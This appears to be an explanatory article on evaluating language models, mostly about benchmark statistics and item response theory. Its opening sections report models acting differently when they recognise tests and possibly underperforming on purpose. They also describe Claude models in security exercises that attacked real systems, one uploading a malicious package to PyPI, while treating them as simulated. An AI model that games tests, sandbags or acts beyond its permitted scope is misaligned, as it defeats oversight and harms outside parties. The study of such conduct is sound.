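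Altering a model's internal state has produced larger effects. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. This may be because recognising tests had improved its conduct, or because the suppression made it less able to notice that a request was suspicious.

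Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The first drop is therefore weak evidence that models behave better for an examiner, since both additions may have made them more cautious, much as other changes of wording do. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, but a hypothetical request also differs in meaning from a real one.

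Across these models, detecting tests, registering them internally and responding to cues were mostly unrelated. Only one of 15 correlations between different measures was significant: models that were better at detecting tests changed their compliance less when the framing of harmful requests changed. The various studies therefore mostly measure different things, and the effect on answers has to be measured separately, even when a model's detection score is high.

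### Ability and conduct

Recognition matters less for most tests of ability, because a model that doesn't know the answer to a virology question can't produce it just by noticing that the question comes from an exam. But it may recall a published answer or look for the answer key online. A model could also deliberately perform below its ability, which would make its score too low.

In tests of values and conduct, the desired answer is often obvious. Almost any capable model can work out that it should refuse to help with a poisoning, so a refusal in a recognisable test is weaker evidence of what the model would do elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which models were more sensitive to safety tests than to ability tests. But in another study it cites, compliance differed between conditions by more than 1% in only five of 25 models.

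Models also seem to recognise the two kinds of test in different ways. Donnelly and colleagues counted two kinds of remark in the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained each.

| Prompts | "This is a test question" | "Someone is evaluating me" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5 | 14.0 |
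| WildChat (real conversations) | 7.5 | 9.5 |

A model that calls an MMLU item a test question may only be describing the item's format. The remarks about HarmBench are more worrying because they concern the purpose of the request. The model also suspected tests in real conversations (last row). Some of those suspicions may have been correct, since people try to trick public chatbots to see what happens.

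### Real systems taken for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The task was to find a secret on the computers of a fictional company. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic later showed the outputs from the session one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such outputs as real in only about 1% of its steps. It could recognise the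 signs in isolation, but the exercise and its own earlier actions seem to have led it to explain them away.

Anthropic also replayed the session from shortly before the model committed to the upload. When Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real, the model said they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. It gave up its original route to PyPI only after a message stated outright that the site was on the live internet. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about belief based on the models' own statements.

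Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Proof that the company was real barely affected its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access cut how often it acted against the target from 69% to 23%. A test that varied only how real the target looked would have missed the effect of the notice.

These incidents reverse the usual worry, because a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse in a test than in ordinary use, and the test may then exaggerate the danger. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In all of those runs it treated at least part of the situation as fake, and it was right. But if a model also mistakes real systems for simulations, q rises and the test becomes a better guide to what it will do, because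 it behaves recklessly on real systems too. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this mistake, since many training tasks are simulated.

### Realistic prompts, real conversations and varied cues

One remedy is to remove the signs of a test, such as lettered options and invented names. Singh and Chaudhary rewrote 200 prompts that six small models had classed as tests, and on average the models classed 48.2% of the new versions as real use. They did not measure whether the models also answered differently. Realistic detail may not be enough, because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended more on the plausibility of the task than on the realism of the scenario. Even when a model's output shows no suspicion of a test, researchers can't be sure that it took the prompt as real. Rewriting may also change a question's difficulty, which makes the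 new score hard to compare with the old one.

Researchers can avoid invented scenarios by sampling real use. In a method from OpenAI that Li and colleagues describe, researchers take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. The user's words are genuine, but the earlier replies came from another model. Li and colleagues found that traces of that model still affected judgements of whether a conversation was a test, even after they replaced the last nine messages. Studying rare requests also requires large samples. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the kind of request a researcher wants to study, finding 100 takes about a million conversations. A replayed conversation also can't show what a model would do to a live system.

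Researchers can also give a model the same request with different cues and compare its answers, which is the most direct way to estimate d. Nayan and colleagues recommend adding harmless prompts as a control. In their study, compliance with these prompts varied by only 0.14 percentage points on average, so random variation could not explain the larger effects. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, instead compared questions that already differed in how test-like they were. Fine-tuning on harmful advice had changed the models' answers to the most test-like questions at least as much as their other answers. This is some evidence that recognition did not hide the change, though Kaplan notes that it doesn't rule out deliberate concealment.

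If cues about whether it is being tested don't change a model's behaviour, testing may have no effect on it, or it may not have treated the cues as credible. Reading the model's internal state could in principle show which explanation is right, but current methods aren't reliable enough. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal state using ten probes and two other families of methods, but none did so reliably. They also had full access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

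## How many questions, answers and models a result rests on

Luck can distort a score even if the model has never seen the questions and treats them like any other request. Every study samples questions, replies and models. The thousand test problems in GSM8K are a few of the word problems someone could write. The model's reply to each problem is one of many it could have given. The models in the study are a few of those that exist or that developers could train. A large sample of one doesn't make up for a small sample of another. Ten thousand replies from one model to the GSM8K problem about Janet's ducks would show precisely how often it solves that problem, but little about its arithmetic in general and nothing about other models.

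### More questions or more answers

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with a fresh sample. For a model with accuracy p that answers n independent questions once each, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the margin of error is about 9.6 points either way.

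Part of this variation arises because some questions are harder than others, and part because the model's answers to the same question differ from run to run. If the model answers each question K times, the square of the standard error is

(B + W/K)/n.

B is the variance of the success probabilities pᵢ across questions, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance within a question. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each question in half of the set and a 30% chance of solving each of the others. Its accuracy is 60%, B is 0.09 and W is 0.15. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

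| Design | Answers in total | Benchmark accuracy (these questions only) | Generalized accuracy (all such questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 answer each | 100 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 100 questions, 10 answers each | 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 questions, 1,000 answers each | 100,000 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 answer each | 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

With 100 questions, the standard error for generalized accuracy can't fall below 3.0 points no matter how many times the model answers each one, because those questions may happen to be easier or harder than most. Asking 1,000 questions once each halves the standard error.

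The usual formula gives 4.9 points for the first design, which is right for generalized accuracy but too high for benchmark accuracy. NIST shows the same problem with real data from GPQA-Diamond, where the usual intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than necessary. The data come from Keller and colleagues, who tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They analysed the results with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, treating the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. This extra precision depends on further assumptions, such as how the difficulties are distributed.

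The analysis also separates B from W, which helps a tester decide whether to add questions or repeat the existing ones. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others, so adding questions would help most. More of the variation on the logic task came from inconsistent answers to the same question, so repeating questions would be more useful there.

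Collecting more answers to each question can add very little reliability. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one answer per question to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

They also repeat Evan Miller's warning against setting the temperature to 0 to make scores more precise. Suppose that on 100 true-or-false questions, a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, B is 1/12, and with many answers per question the standard error is 2.9 points. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every pᵢ becomes 0 or 1. B triples to 1/4, and the standard error rises to 5.0 points, the same as with a single answer per question at temperature 1. Changing the temperature can also change the score. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3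 and 1, accuracy is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0.

### A score of 60% on 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The final set has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident had rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred, so guessing gives 50%. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Experienced researchers score an estimated 77%.

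Fable 5's score of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or 5.1 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, which barely distinguishes the model from one that guesses. The difference between the model and the researchers is clearer. The researchers' 77% comes from 85 pairs and has a standard error of 4.6 points. The gap is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 13 if the two scores are independent.

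The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals. A proposal appears in almost four pairs on average and in ten at most. A model that misjudges one proposal could therefore get ten pairs wrong, which would lower its score by 11 percentage points. Baig and colleagues set the limit of ten because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, a test with 92 independent pairs has only about a 50% chance of showing that the model is better than guessing. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, would take about 190 pairs. A model reported as "no better than chance" on TASTE may therefore have some judgement or none.

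Low scores are just as hard to interpret. The weakest model scored about 41%, but a model that guessed would score that low or lower about one time in 20, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the model's preferences are the opposite of the researchers'. Ranking the models is also hard. If researchers treat the scores as independent, two models must differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

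### Small sets and scores near the limits

The margin of 1.96 standard errors assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. This assumption works badly for small question sets, especially when scores are near 0 or 100%. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though its accuracy were certain to be 100%. If it answers 19 correctly, the 95% interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) cites Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) as showing that such intervals are unreliable for tests with a few hundred questions or fewer.

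An exact binomial interval avoids the problem by including only the true accuracies that are compatible with the result. A model with an accuracy of 83.2% has a 2.5% chance of getting all 20 questions right (0.832²⁰ ≈ 0.025). Any lower accuracy would make a perfect score even less likely, so the interval runs from 83% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an approximation that is easier to calculate, gives 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers and 76% to 99% for 19. For 60% on 92 independent pairs, the methods give nearly the same interval.

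Another popular method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the observed answers and measures how much their averages vary. If all 20 answers are correct, every new sample is also all correct, so the bootstrap again gives an interval of zero width. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for sets with fewer than 100 questions.

Some tasks need too much computing to set by the hundred. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended AI research problems to measure how well models design experiments. A fixed coding program carries out each experiment, and an attempt can use up to 40 hours on a specialised AI chip. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing, a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true reduction in computing could be as small as an eighth or as large as three quarters. Making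 the interval half as wide, measured in ratios, would take about 32 tasks.

The human baseline also rests on a small sample. It is the best attempt at each task by the experts who tried it, and only two experts tried some tasks. Adding experts could raise the baseline but not lower it, and a higher baseline would lower the model's multiplier.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answer the same questions, a researcher can compare them question by question. Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions with these results:

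| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 730 | 80 | 810 |
| A wrong | 50 | 140 | 190 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Model A answers 81% of 1,000 questions correctly, and model B answers 78%. If the researcher treats the scores as independent, the standard error of A's lead is √((0.81 × 0.19 + 0.78 × 0.22)/1,000), or 1.8 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.5 to 6.5 points, so the models could be equally good.

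This calculation allows for the possibility that A got easier questions than B, which can't have happened here. The 870 questions that both models solved or both failed don't favour either one. Only the 130 others matter, and the paired standard error is

√(80 + 50 − (80 − 50)²/1,000)/1,000,

or 1.1 points. The interval now runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points. Another way to see this is to imagine tossing a coin for each of the 130 questions to decide which model solved it. A split as uneven as 80 to 50 would occur only about 1% of the time.

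Pairing also reduces the number of questions a study needs. If two models disagree as often as A and B do, a paired study would need about 1,100 questions to detect a true lead of three points with 80% power. Giving each model its own random sample would take about 2,800 questions per model. Even with pairing, detecting a one-point lead would take about 10,000 questions.

Researchers need each model's result on every question to run a paired test, because the same published averages of 81% and 78% could arise with many more disagreements between the models. If A alone had solved 180 questions and B alone 150, the paired standard error would again be 1.8 points.

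### Questions from the same source

These calculations, paired or not, assume that the questions are independent, which a thousand versions of the ducks problem would not be. GSM-Symbolic, for example, turns GSM8K problems into templates and generates variants with new names and numbers. A model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others from the same template, so each extra variant adds little information.

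The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar a model's results are within a template. It is 0 if variants of one template are no more alike than problems from different templates, and 1 if they are all equally hard for the model. With m variants per template, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Qiu estimated ρ, the correlation between results on variants of the same template, at 0.74 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. At that value, ten variants from each of ten templates have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.66, so the 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones.

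To measure how much scores vary, Qiu drew 1,000 random tests of each design from a large pool of answers. Each test had 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty levels.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of scores (points) | How often the ordinary 95% interval contains the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

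With ten templates, two tests of the same model could easily differ by ten points. The ordinary interval doesn't reflect this variation, because it is calculated as if all 100 problems were independent, and it is about equally wide in every row. Going from five to ten variants per template reduces the spread by only about 2%, so a team that needs more precision has to find more templates.

The design effect underestimated how much more scores vary when a test uses ten templates instead of 100. It predicted that the spread would be √7.66, or 2.8, times as large, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but each 100-template test used a large share of those available, so the tests had templates in common and their scores varied less. A version of the formula that accounts for the number of available templates predicted the ratio almost exactly.

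On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from 12 programming projects, results within a project are much less alike, with ρ typically around 0.04. Even so, 40 problems from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 drawn at random from the whole set. When all 40 problems came from one project, the textbook formula predicted 1.57 times the usual spread, but the measured figure was 1.16. One reason is that drawing 40 problems from a project with only 44 suitable ones gives almost the same set every time.

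Researchers can widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With ten templates, this raised the share of intervals containing the true score to 93%. Ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ, so Qiu took ρ from a separate trial on 15 other GSM8K questions. The correction also fails for some kinds of score. When solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts counted as a pass, the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time. Because ρ differs between models, a value from one small model may not suit another.

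The formula can fit well for reasons unrelated to a shared source. Qiu grouped the competition problems in MATH-500 by subject and difficulty, and the formula again predicted most of the extra spread. But the ordinary intervals became adequate once every test contained the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, so the groups had mattered only because some tests happened to contain harder material.

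### What counts as one subject

In a study of people, each participant usually counts as one subject. For language models, the choice depends on the claim.

| One subject | What many observations of it measure | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A set of parameters | How one trained model answers | How a model would answer if its developer repeated the training |
| A dated version of a product | How the model, its standing instructions and its safeguards work together at that time | How the next version will behave |
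| A persona, meaning a role that the prompt assigns | How one model plays that role | How the model answers without the role, or how such people answer |
| A conversation | How a model answers after particular earlier messages | How it answers in a new session |

A researcher who gives one model 500 personas, such as a nurse or a farmer, has tested one model with 500 versions of a prompt. The data can show how strongly personas affect the model's answers, but they can't support a claim about 500 individuals. Messages within a conversation are not separate subjects either, because each reply depends on the earlier messages. Lin recommends choosing the unit of analysis before the study and repeating the whole questionnaire in independent sessions.

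In Didenko and colleagues' test of cultural values, 20 models choose between two reasonable courses of action. Changes such as a different role or topic could move a model's score by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same order. The results are therefore better evidence of which models lean further towards one set of values than of any model's exact position.

### How repeated queries produce tiny p-values

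A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. Suppose a model chooses the first of two job applicants in 52% of its replies to one prompt. After 100 replies, this looks like chance. After 10,000 replies, the p-value is about 0.00006, and after a million it is too small to have any practical meaning. These p-values are correct for that model and prompt. Presenting them as evidence about language models or hiring decisions in general is pseudoreplication, because it counts replies from one model to one prompt as independent subjects.

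Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested whether models give better answers after discussion. Three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, estimated the number of disks in a jar in each of 14 photographs, then discussed their estimates in groups of three. Averages of the groups' answers were more accurate than averages of individual estimates (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸³).

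Fourteen photographs can't provide evidence about photographs in general as strong as a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸³ implies. If discussion improved the estimate for every one of them, a simple test that counts each photograph once would give a p-value of 2/2¹⁴, or about 0.0001. At least one of the study's other extreme p-values (3 × 10⁻⁷⁹) comes from a test on bootstrap distributions, in which the data points are averages of samples drawn repeatedly by computer from the same answers. The researcher chooses how many averages to draw, and by drawing more can make the p-value of any consistent difference as small as desired. If two sets of N such averages don't overlap at all, the test statistic is about √(1.5N). It is 5.4 for 20 averages per set and 19.4 for 250, which is also the statistic behind the p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸³.

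Discussion may still help. The groups' agreed answers were also more accurate than the average of their members' first estimates, and a second study with 100 research papers had similar results. But that study's 600 group ratings come from six groups per paper, all made up of the same three models. The ratings are good evidence about how these three models discuss papers, but much weaker evidence about models in general.

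### Models that make the same mistakes

Testing more models adds less information if they resemble one another. Many are versions of the same earlier model, and others learned from similar text or from each other's answers. If the results of 20 models have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, so the 20 models carry about as much information as two independent ones.

Researchers can look for dependence between two models' failures by counting the questions both fail. In the earlier example, A failed 19% of the questions and B failed 22%. If their failures were independent, both would fail about 42 of the 1,000 questions, but both failed 140. Much of this overlap may be because some questions are hard. If the models also give the same wrong answers, shared training material or a faulty answer key becomes a more likely explanation.

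Agreement alone is harder to interpret. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models classified 90 items from an astronomy study. Two leading models from different companies gave 67 of them the same label, for a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.60. Two human annotators reached only 0.17. Without a trustworthy answer key, we can't tell whether the models applied the definitions more consistently than the people did or share a bias.

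Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found more direct evidence that similarity matters. Discussion did not improve the answers of groups of three copies of one model. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they can correct few of one another's errors.

Statistical methods that account for groups of related observations need enough groups to be reliable. If the claim is about models, each model is a group. Didenko and colleagues cite a usual minimum of about 50 groups, and warn that with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Lin recommends using methods that correct for small numbers of groups, and reporting the number of groups and how strongly results within them were correlated.

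A single model is enough to show that a task is possible for a language model. Testing one version on many questions can also give an accurate description of that version. But results from one model can't show that an ability is common among models or that it grows with size.

To learn what a fine-tuning method typically does, a researcher has to repeat the fine-tuning several times and count each run as one observation. Fine-tuning involves chance, for example in the order of the training texts, so another run might produce a different result. If a researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model on medical text, leaves another copy unchanged, and asks each 10,000 questions, the answers can show that those two copies differ, but not what the method does in general.

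### Many comparisons and selective reporting

The more results a study produces, the more likely it is that some stand out by luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on TASTE, and the models' scores ranged from about 41% to 60%. If all 19 had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the range would have been almost the same, with the lowest score averaging about 40% and the highest about 60%.

Other results suggest that Fable 5 has some ability to judge proposals. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a second format in which it rated one proposal at a time. But both formats use the same pairs, so the two gains aren't independent evidence. The model also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies only about 23% on the other 18. A score so far below 50% suggests a consistent bias. Baig and colleagues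 found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, and the models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points when the question was removed from the prompt. Testing Fable 5 on new pairs would show more reliably whether its lead was luck.

The number of comparisons grows quickly when researchers also vary the prompt. Arawjo gives the example of a developer choosing between eight models and five prompts on a set of 30 questions, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs to compare. If all the combinations were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce about 39 false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.00006 here. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it can hide real differences. Arawjo considers it too strict when the comparisons share the same questions, because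 their results tend to rise and fall together.

Checking the results repeatedly during a study also makes false positives more likely. A researcher who tests for significance at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. This is another reason to fix the stopping rule in advance, and Lin advises also fixing the plan for handling multiple comparisons in advance.

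Readers can allow for multiple comparisons only if they know how many there were. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good one on 20 question sets and publishes only the ten on which its own model did better. Every published score may be correct, but together they wrongly suggest that the company's model is better. Readers could discover the omission from a list of all the tests planned and run, but not from standard errors for the ten published scores.

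Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed within hours. The model's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) fell from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. The older model's rate went from about three times the newer one's to almost five times. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to give its best estimate of the models' performance. The changes show that a reported figure can be off by more than the chance variation that a standard error measures, but they aren't evidence of selective reporting.

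A study can also reach different conclusions from the same runs, depending on the measure it uses. Sherburn reports two trends for the leading models. Measured by how much computing they save, their performance had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their performance showed no such acceleration when measured by final scores, and doubled about every 14.6 months.

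## Estimating an underlying ability from many answers

Even a precise score doesn't show which questions a model solved. Web of Lies, a task in BIG-Bench Hard, has 250 questions about whether a person is telling the truth, given what others say about each other. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses records in which the model BgGPT solved 122 of these questions and the model Hebrew-Gemma solved 128. BgGPT's 122 were exactly the questions whose answer is "Yes", and Hebrew-Gemma's 128 were exactly those whose answer is "No". Each model would get this result if it gave the same answer to every question.

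Better models with similar totals can also differ in which questions they answer correctly. Of 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard questions, a small model from the Phi-3 family solved 3,253 and a much larger DeepSeek model solved 3,239. Exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 of the questions.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers as well as the total. It estimates each model's unobserved ability along with the properties of each question.

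### A curve for each question

The theory gives every question a curve that shows how the probability of a right answer, P, changes with ability:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Ability | The model's position on the scale |
| b | Difficulty | The ability at which P is halfway between c and d |
| a | Discrimination | How steeply the curve rises around b |
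| c | Floor | The probability for a model of very low ability, for example by guessing |
| d | Ceiling | The probability for a model of very high ability |

On a four-option question with a = 1.5, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 1, a model with an ability of 1 answers correctly with probability 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 86%. For a model with an ability of −1, the probability is 39%. If a were only 0.5, the figures would be 72% and 53%, and the question would distinguish the two models less well.

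Many studies use simpler versions. The two-parameter model sets c to 0 and d to 1. The one-parameter model, or Rasch model, also gives every question the same discrimination, a, so two language models with equal totals on the same questions always get the same ability estimate. In the two-parameter model, a right answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination. Suppose three questions have a difficulty of 0 and discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5. A language model that solves only the first gets an ability estimate of about 0.2, and one that solves only the third gets about −1.4.

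### Estimating abilities and questions together

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 for each right or wrong answer. They don't know the models' abilities or the questions' properties, so a program searches for the values of both that make the whole table most probable. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the abilities while holding the questions' properties fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

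The resulting scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference θ − b. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every a also leaves them unchanged. Researchers usually set the scale so that the abilities in their sample have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 0 is then the sample average, and an ability of 2 is not twice an ability of 1. The same model would get a lower number in a sample of stronger models.

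How precisely researchers can estimate a question's difficulty and discrimination depends mainly on how many different models answered it. Takayama and Shimizu point out that studies often have only tens or hundreds of models, far fewer than the people who take a large exam.

### Choosing the next question

A question that a model will almost certainly solve, or almost certainly fail, adds little to the estimate of its ability. In the two-parameter model, a question provides a²P(1 − P) units of information, where a is the question's discrimination and P is the probability of a correct answer. This is highest when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability. With a = 1.5, a matched question provides 0.56 units, and one whose difficulty is two points below the model's ability provides 0.10. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the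 total information. Fifty matched questions therefore give a standard error of 0.19, and reaching the same standard error with the easy questions would take about 280 of them.

An adaptive test uses its current estimate of a model's ability to pick questions. After each answer, the program updates the estimate and asks the unused question that provides the most information. Strong and weak models may both solve about half of their questions, so accuracy is no longer a useful score. The ability estimate takes into account that the strong models' questions were harder.

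Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this to models that were still in training. They estimated the properties of the questions in six sets, including GSM8K and MMLU, from the answers of 102 other models, then tested between 61 and 94 saved versions of each of six models. They measured the error in predicting a model's rank on one set from its rank on another set meant to measure the same ability. They also measured how much the score varied from one saved version to the next, relative to its overall change during training. Lower figures are better for both.

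| Measure | Questions per set | Random questions, accuracy | Random questions, ability | Adaptive questions, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation during training | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in prediction comes from estimating ability instead of accuracy, while choosing questions adaptively mainly makes scores more stable. With 500 questions, adaptive choice hardly improves prediction but halves the fluctuation in scores. An earlier method used item response theory to pick a fixed subset, averaging 143 questions per set. It predicted ranks almost as well as an adaptive test of the same length (8.7 against 8.6), but its scores fluctuated about three times as much.

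Adaptive tests also tend to avoid questions with errors, because stronger models do little better than weaker ones on these questions, which gives the questions low estimated discrimination. Random selections of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while adaptive selections contained 0.01.

The method is weakest for the best new models. If none of the 102 original models solved a question, the estimates can't show how hard it is. A stronger model quickly reaches these questions, and the test can't choose well among them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly with results from new models.

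### Questions that stronger models get "wrong"

Stronger models should agree with an answer key more often than weaker ones if the key is correct, and less often if it is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used this to search for errors in seven question sets with 20,986 items, which were given to 114 models. Three of the sets have factual answers, and the other four ask which of several replies to a user is best.

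Their method fits two curves to each item, one with the ceiling d set to 1 and one with d set to 0, which makes the curve fall as ability rises. With a = 1.5, b = 0 and c = 0.6, for example, the falling curve predicts that a model's answer matches the key 49% of the time if its ability is −1 and 11% of the time if its ability is 1. The method flags an item if the falling curve makes the observed answers more probable than the rising one does. Land and Bikel estimated the abilities beforehand from 16,300 items on which stronger models clearly did better, so that faulty keys would not distort the estimates.

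The method flagged 874 items. In one of them, the reply marked as better in the answer key claims that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. It flagged only five of the 1,317 GSM8K problems, but almost a third of the hard chat items in a set called RM-Bench. Many errors came from mechanical rules for building the sets or from uncorrected mistakes in older sets.

Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key, not counting items with no single best answer. If those count as faulty too, 81% of all the flagged items were faulty, compared with 3% of the rest. A much simpler method, which counts how often the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5% on its own top 200, so the curves gain only a few items at the top of the list.

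GPT-5.4, not people, produced the reference labels behind these percentages, after reading other strong models' arguments for and against each key. It was also one of the 114 models, although leaving its answers out hardly changed the order of the suspicious items. The more serious problem is that strong models may share a mistake. If they all choose the same tempting wrong answer, the method will flag a correct key as an error, and GPT-5.4 may wrongly confirm the error. Land and Bikel suspect that this explains six flagged items in GPQA-Diamond, whose keys experts had checked. They treat the flagged items as a list for review and leave the decision to human auditors, like those who rechecked MMLU and HLE.

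Six of the 114 models were reward models, which developers train to score other models' replies. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with the answer key on 78% of the flagged items in the sets about which reply is best, while similar models agreed on 38%. It may have seen the items in training, since its 40 million training examples came from public collections of the same kind. Alternatively, its developers may have chosen training data or model versions that gave good scores on these public tests. Skywork has not released the training data, and the answers alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

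### Scores that rise together

Factor analysis uses scores on whole tests to infer a few unobserved quantities, called factors. It models each score as a weighted sum of the factors plus an error specific to that test. The weights are called loadings. With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72.

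In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Language models show the same pattern, often more strongly. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores among 591 models, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten question sets.

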